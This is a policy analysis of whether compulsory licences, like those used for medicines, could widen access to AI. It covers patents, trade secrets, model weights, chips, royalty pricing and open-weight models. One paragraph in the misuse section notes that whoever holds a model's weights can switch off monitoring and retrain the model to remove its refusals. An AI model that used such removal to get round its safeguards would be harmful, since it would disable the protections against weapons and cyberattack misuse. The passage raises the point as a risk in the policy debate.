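Some scholars want similar duties for AI itself. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for regulating parts of the industry as governments have regulated railways and telephone networks. One of their proposals is a neutrality rule requiring a company that sells access to a model or to cloud computing to serve all customers on equal terms. The company could not, for example, give its own application better access than a competitor's. Neutral access differs from a licence on the model because the developer keeps the weights and customers only use the model as a service.

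In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep innovative rivals out of AI for long. They think the leading companies are protected instead by their control of "complementary assets", above all computing infrastructure and large stores of non-public data. Early success brings further advantages, such as feedback from users that improves the model. They suggest that governments might preserve competition by breaking up control of these assets or forcing companies to share them, though they expect strong political opposition. Writing in 2024 with Meta in mind, they thought the best hope might instead be a "rogue" technology giant that chose openness for its own reasons.

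The main objection to forced access is that models and data are not scarce enough to justify it. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and anyone may download the weights of capable "open-weight" models. A public web page also remains available to everyone else after one developer uses it. American courts that have applied the "essential facilities" doctrine, which can oblige a monopolist to share something its rivals need, ask whether a rival could reasonably duplicate it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court also warned that forced sharing can reduce the incentive to invest.

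This is a strong objection to forcing a single developer to share its model. The objection would weaken if one company moved far ahead and the makers of open-weight models stopped releasing them. It is much less persuasive for Google's click data, which a rival cannot collect without a comparable number of users, or for compute, which is expensive and which two customers cannot use at once.

### Redistribution

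India's proposal would compel authors and publishers to share their work with AI companies, and the companies to pay for it. In December 2025 a committee set up by the country's industry department published a working paper, *Generative AI and Copyright*, that recommended a mandatory blanket licence. A blanket licence covers all works of a kind at a set rate, without separate negotiations. Developers could train on any copyright work they had lawful access to, and the owner could not opt out.

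A developer would pay nothing until it commercialised its system, and would then owe a percentage of its revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A single non-profit body would collect the money and pass it on to copyright owners. Under the plan, developers that had already trained and commercialised their systems would have to pay as well. The plan was a proposal for public comment, and India would have to change its copyright law to carry it out.

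Supporters of such a licence argue that a developer cannot bargain with millions of authors, and that most authors could not find out whether a developer had used their work or afford to sue if it had. A right to opt out mainly helps owners with the staff to enforce it. With a blanket licence, a start-up gets the same access as a large company, and a small publisher gets paid without hiring a lawyer. Basing the royalty on revenue also avoids the need to measure each work's contribution to a model, which nobody can do reliably. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented, preferring to let developers train without payment unless the owner opted out.

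The payment for each work could be tiny. If a developer earned $10 billion and the rate were 1%, it would owe $100 million. Divided equally among 100 million works, that is $1 each. The collecting body could pay more for some works, but it would then need a way to judge their value, the problem that the flat rate avoids.

There is also an economic case against paying for all training data. Researchers, governments and open-source programmers would publish most of their work without a royalty, so paying them does little to increase the supply. The material most at risk comes from independent websites and specialist forums that depend on visitors. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said in 2025 that Google crawled 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, and OpenAI crawled 1,500. Owners who lose their visitors may put their work behind a paywall or stop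 producing it.

A narrower licence would cover only valuable material that owners would otherwise withdraw, and only where private bargaining had failed. It would set a minimum payment and leave existing deals alone. This is the better design if the aim is to keep useful material available, although somebody would have to decide which sites qualify. If the aim is to share the profits of AI with the people whose work went into it, the objection to paying authors who would have published anyway is much weaker, because they may deserve a share regardless.

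A compulsory licence on the models would send money in the opposite direction, because licensees would pay royalties to the AI company, as Natco paid Bayer for sorafenib. At a royalty of 5%, a licensee with $1 billion in sales would pay the developer $50 million. The licence could spread an AI windfall (very large profits earned by one or a few companies) only if competition between licensees lowered prices. The benefit would go mostly to people and businesses that buy AI services, and someone who lost a job to AI might get very little.

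Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would instead pledge in advance to give away a share of any extreme profits, defined relative to the size of the world economy. This would move money directly to other people without giving rivals access to the technology, but it would bind only the companies that signed.

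## Would a licence that works for a medicine work for AI?

A generic manufacturer with a patent licence can usually make an HIV pill. But a patent licence covers very little of what a company needs to offer a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day.

| What a provider needs | What keeps others from having it | Does a patent licence reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for training and running the model | Patents on some, secrecy around others | Only the patented ones |
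| Model weights | Secrecy and computer security | No |
| Training data | Secrecy, copyright, privacy law and private contracts | No |
| Know-how | Only the developer's staff have it | No |
| Chips | Patents, and a shortage of factories able to make them | Only the patents, under a stricter rule |
| Power and data centres | The cost and the time needed to build them | No |

A company that only wants to run someone else's finished model does not need the training data or most of the know-how, but it still needs the weights, the chips and the electricity.

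### Who would gain from a licence on AI patents?

Patents protect medicines well because a generic has to contain the same active ingredient as the original, so a rival cannot design around a patent on that ingredient. AI developers can often reach a similar result by another method, and researchers have published many of the best methods. For example, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a 2017 paper.

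Developers mostly keep their weights and training details secret. To patent a training method, they would have to publish it, and they could rarely tell whether a rival was using it inside its own data centre. American AI patents are also vulnerable to legal challenge. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started—But It’s Coming Fast* suggests that they are more at risk from the rules on what counts as a patentable invention than from the requirements of novelty and non-obviousness.

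A licence on the large developers' own patents would therefore give rivals little. OpenAI has already pledged to use its patents in a way that supports innovation. A lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law on OpenAI Patent Pledge* reads the pledge as letting other companies use the technology as long as they do not sue OpenAI for infringement.

Most of the patent owners now going to court are outsiders suing the large developers. On 12 November 2026 Flinn, a small Texas company, sued Anthropic over patents on "attention", the technique by which a model weighs the relevance of different parts of its input (Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). It sued OpenAI the same day over the same five patents, according to *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter analysis that ChatGPT wrote from the two complaints.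 No court has yet decided whether the patents are valid or whether either company infringes them.

If the patents hold up, a compulsory licence on them would protect OpenAI and Anthropic. Both already have the weights, chips and staff, and they would pay a royalty instead of risking a court order. The foundation that licenses the University of Tennessee's inventions sued Anthropic in July over neural-network patents, which The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* describes as probably the first patent case against the company. The foundation wants an order against further infringement as well as damages (The Sociable, 2026). In August, the company Many Worlds 2T Innovations accused OpenAI of infringing five patents on retrieval, personalisation and content generation (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and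 Content Generation*).

Smaller developers could use the same licence, but patent owners have less reason to sue a company with little revenue. The benefit may be modest even for large developers. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts have often refused to order an infringer to stop when the patent owner sells no competing product, and have awarded the owner money instead.

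### Could a government compel the transfer of secrets?

Trade secrets would be a more useful target for a compulsory licence. Article 39 of TRIPS requires WTO members to let whoever lawfully controls secret information prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". To qualify, the information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model easily meet this test, but the protection doesn't prevent a rival from independently training a similar model.

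Gurgula and Hull (2021), in *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets*, argue that Article 39 of TRIPS leaves room for compulsory licences. TRIPS expressly forbids such licences for trade marks but does not mention them for trade secrets, and Gurgula and Hull infer that each country may decide. Their reading seems the better one, because Article 39 is aimed at theft, breach of contract and similar conduct, and a company that receives information under a government order has done none of these. An opponent could still infer the opposite, because TRIPS sets detailed conditions for overriding a patent and none for overriding a secret.

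Gurgula and Hull wrote their proposal with Covid vaccines in mind. The government would order the transfer of information and become a party to the licence alongside the owner and the licensee. It would pick a licensee with a suitable plant and some experience, and the licence would list the documents to hand over and any training the owner's staff must give. The licensee could not pass the information on. It would have to keep its computer systems secure, bind its employees to secrecy and keep protecting the information after the licence ended. The government would guarantee these promises and compensate the owner if the licensee broke them. For payment, they point to the usual rate for patent licences on medicines, 2% to 4% of the generic's price.

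There is a precedent for such an order. In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission settled an antitrust case against the drug company Mallinckrodt by requiring it to share the patents and trade secrets behind a hormone treatment with a chosen licensee. Mallinckrodt had to deliver its manufacturing records, open its production sites and make staff available to answer questions, and the order provided for an independent monitor. However, the order was a remedy for anti-competitive conduct, and it bound a company under the jurisdiction of US courts.

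Levine and Sarnoff (2023) go further in *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing*. After surveying the powers that governments already hold, they call compulsion "unobjectionable whenever there is a need to protect lives, health, or the economy". A government would most likely use the economic ground for AI, and that ground is very broad, since almost any valuable technology matters to the economy.

Gurgula and Hull acknowledge the risks of compulsory trade secret licences. If a licensee breaks a patent licence, the owner still has the patent and can license someone else, but once a licensee leaks a trade secret, the owner has nothing left to license. The owner would normally choose a licensee it trusted, but under a compulsory licence the government chooses. The licensee's employees may take the secret to their next job, and a government that has promised compensation might plead sovereign immunity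 when the owner tries to collect. These risks help to explain why companies resist the idea, and EU legislators left any duty to disclose trade secrets out of their crisis regulation.

Model weights would be far easier to transfer than a vaccine process because they are a file containing the whole model. A licensee with a copy could start serving customers without training anything, but a thief could use a stolen copy in the same way. When the licence ended, the licensee would have to delete its copies, and nobody could fully verify that it had. The licensee could also have used the licensed model's answers to train its own model, and it would keep that benefit unless the licence prohibited this and somebody enforced the ban.

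Know-how presents the opposite problem. The engineers who built a model know which experiments failed, how to clean the data and how to keep a training run going across many thousands of chips, and much of this is not written down. Gurgula and Hull see no obvious way to make a foreign company's employees travel to a licensee and teach it, though they suggest that some of the teaching could happen over video calls. AI companies usually acquire such knowledge by hiring people who have it. A compulsory licence could therefore give a rival a finished model, but probably not the ability to build the next one.

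A government that compelled a developer to hand over training data would have to override other people's rights as well as the developer's. Some of the data belongs to publishers who licensed it only to that developer, and some of it is personal information.

### Why chips are harder still

TRIPS is stricter about compulsory licences for semiconductor patents than for medicine patents. Article 31(c), which IPPT's *Article 31* reproduces, allows use of semiconductor technology without the owner's consent only for public non-commercial purposes or to remedy conduct that a court or administrative body has found anti-competitive. A government could therefore authorise the use of chip patents for a public research computer, but it would need a finding of anti-competitive conduct before it could authorise a private company to make the chips for a commercial cloud service. TRIPS applies the same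 limits to compulsory licences on chip layouts, which countries protect separately from patents.

Even an unrestricted licence would do little for most countries. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips but does not manufacture them. It relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A licensee would need a comparable factory or would have to compete with Nvidia for capacity at TSMC. It would also need the detailed layout files, advanced memory chips and the software that programmers use to run models on the hardware.

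Governments were ready to let other manufacturers make Tamiflu, but few were able to. Compulsory licences for chip patents would have a similar problem, and a leading chip factory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build. Governments that want more compute would do better to buy it or build data centres.

### How far would the price fall?

Suppose a government did manage to license a model together with its weights, and several licensees had enough chips to serve everyone who wanted it. Each licensee sells the service at price *p*, spends *c* on running the model and pays the developer a share *r* of its sales. Its profit per unit is *p* − *rp* − *c*. If competition removes that profit, the price settles at:

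*p* = *c* / (1 − *r*)

All the figures in this table are assumed, starting from a service that the developer sells for $10.

| Running cost | Royalty | Licensed price | Price cut | Developer's royalty per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5% | $5.26 | 47% | $0.26 |
| $1 | 5% | $1.05 | 89% | $0.05 |
| $5 | 50% | $10.00 | None | $5.00 |
| $1 | 50% | $2.00 | 80% | $1.00 |

The running cost affects the price much more than an ordinary royalty does. India's licence for sorafenib cut the price by 97% because the drug cost far less to make than Bayer charged. With a 5% royalty, the same cut here would require a running cost of about 30 cents.

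Closed developers rarely publish their running costs, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an estimate in March 2025. Renting the chips that served its models would have cost about $87,000 for one day, and charging full price for every request that day would have brought in about $562,000. The cost was therefore about 15.5% of the list price. At that ratio, a service priced at $10 would cost $1.55 to run, and its licensed price would be $1.63. The estimate is old by the standards of the field and leaves out the cost of training and research. DeepSeek also earned much less than $562,000, because many people used its models for free.

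A real licensee would probably do worse than the formula suggests. It might have older chips, or too few customers to keep them busy, and either would raise its cost per request. Compute is also limited, which the ingredients of a pill usually are not. If ten licensees bid for the same chips, the rent goes up and the chip owners take some of what customers were supposed to save.

### Would developers still invest?

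The price example also shows why developers would object. With a running cost of $1, the developer earns $9 on each sale before its research and training costs. Under a 5% licence it receives five cents on each sale a rival makes, and it has to match the rival's price to keep its own customers. If training had cost $1 billion, licensees would need $20 billion in sales before the royalties covered that cost.

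Governments could address this by setting a much higher royalty. As the table shows, a 50% royalty still leaves an 80% price cut when the running cost is $1, and royalties would repay the $1 billion after $2 billion in sales. When the running cost is $5, the same royalty eliminates the price cut. TRIPS sets no ceiling on the payment for a patent, so governments need not start from the 2% to 6% common for medicines. But a regulator would need to know the developer's costs, including those of failed experiments, and the developer would have a strong incentive to overstate them.

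Even with a high royalty, some AI developers might release their best models later or only to selected customers if release exposed the models to a compulsory licence. This would reduce the access that the policy was meant to widen. A drug company must sell its drug to earn anything from it, whereas an AI developer can use a model internally, for example to write software or do research. Historical studies of compulsory licensing provide little evidence of how likely developers are to hold models back, since the companies studied could not use their products internally like this.

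### Could a licence arrive in time?

India's three-year wait before anyone can apply for a licence is tolerable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades. But leading AI developers release new models several times a year, so a licence that took two years to negotiate, review and appeal would often cover a model that most customers had already stopped using.

A government could move faster in an emergency, when TRIPS lets it skip negotiating over a patent. It could also create a standing duty that applied to each new model, much as the Google search remedy requires continuing access to some kinds of data. A standing duty on patents would be hard to reconcile with the rule in Article 31 that authorities consider each authorisation on its individual merits, though competition law or a new statute on access to models might avoid the problem. Legislators would still have to decide in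 advance which companies and models the duty covered.

An old model can also be good enough for some tasks, such as sorting a tax office's letters. But the less a buyer needs the latest system, the more likely a free model will do instead.

### Borders and misuse

A country can always license the patents it has granted, but it cannot so easily obtain a model's weights from a server in another country. Gurgula and Hull note that an order against a foreign owner may depend on whether courts in the owner's country agree to enforce it, and many countries have no treaty requiring them to. A country with a large market can apply pressure in other ways, such as fining a local subsidiary or excluding the developer's products. A small country has less leverage, and the developer could withdraw.

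The developer's government may also forbid the transfer. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring an export licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. A similar rule in future could make it illegal for an American company to obey a foreign compulsory licence. Medicine licences often led to trade pressure, but the patent owner's government could not stop an Indian factory from making the pills, whereas a developer's government might be able to stop a licensee from receiving the weights.

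There are sometimes good reasons to stop a model's weights from being shared. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and monitor how customers use them. Someone who holds the weights can switch off the monitoring and often retrain the model to remove the refusals. Each additional licensee also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. A government that revokes a licence cannot recall copies that have already been made.

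The usual answer is supervised remote access, in which the developer or a trusted operator keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off a customer. This protects the weights much better and would also let a country without advanced chips use the model.

It also gives up much of what makes a compulsory licence effective. A generic manufacturer does not depend on the patent owner for supply, while a remote customer depends on the operator for every request. If the developer is the operator, a regulator would have to control the price, the quality of service and the grounds for refusing a customer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how hard people would fight over those grounds. An independent operator in a secure data centre could reduce dependence on the developer, but it would need the weights and the developer's trust.

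### What open-weight models already supply

Many capable open-weight models are already available without a compulsory licence. Their developers usually allow commercial use, sometimes with conditions, and many charge no royalty. When there is no royalty, *r* in the formula above is zero, and price competition between companies that host the same model should push the price towards the running cost.

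A compulsory licence would therefore add only the capabilities that closed models have and open ones lack. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed models by months rather than years, so they would often have caught up by the time a licence was granted. The gap may not matter at all for translation, routine programming or answering questions about public services, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital that needs the most accurate system or to a company defending itself against attackers who use better models.

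The supply of open weights depends on developers' decisions, which governments do not control. A developer can stop releasing weights when its models become more valuable or more dangerous, although it cannot take back versions that people have already downloaded. Open weights carry the same risk of misuse as licensed weights, and there is no list of who has them. They usually come without the training data or the full training method, so the recipient can adapt the model but may not be able to build its successor. A country with few data centres would have to rent compute abroad to run an open or a licensed model for many users.
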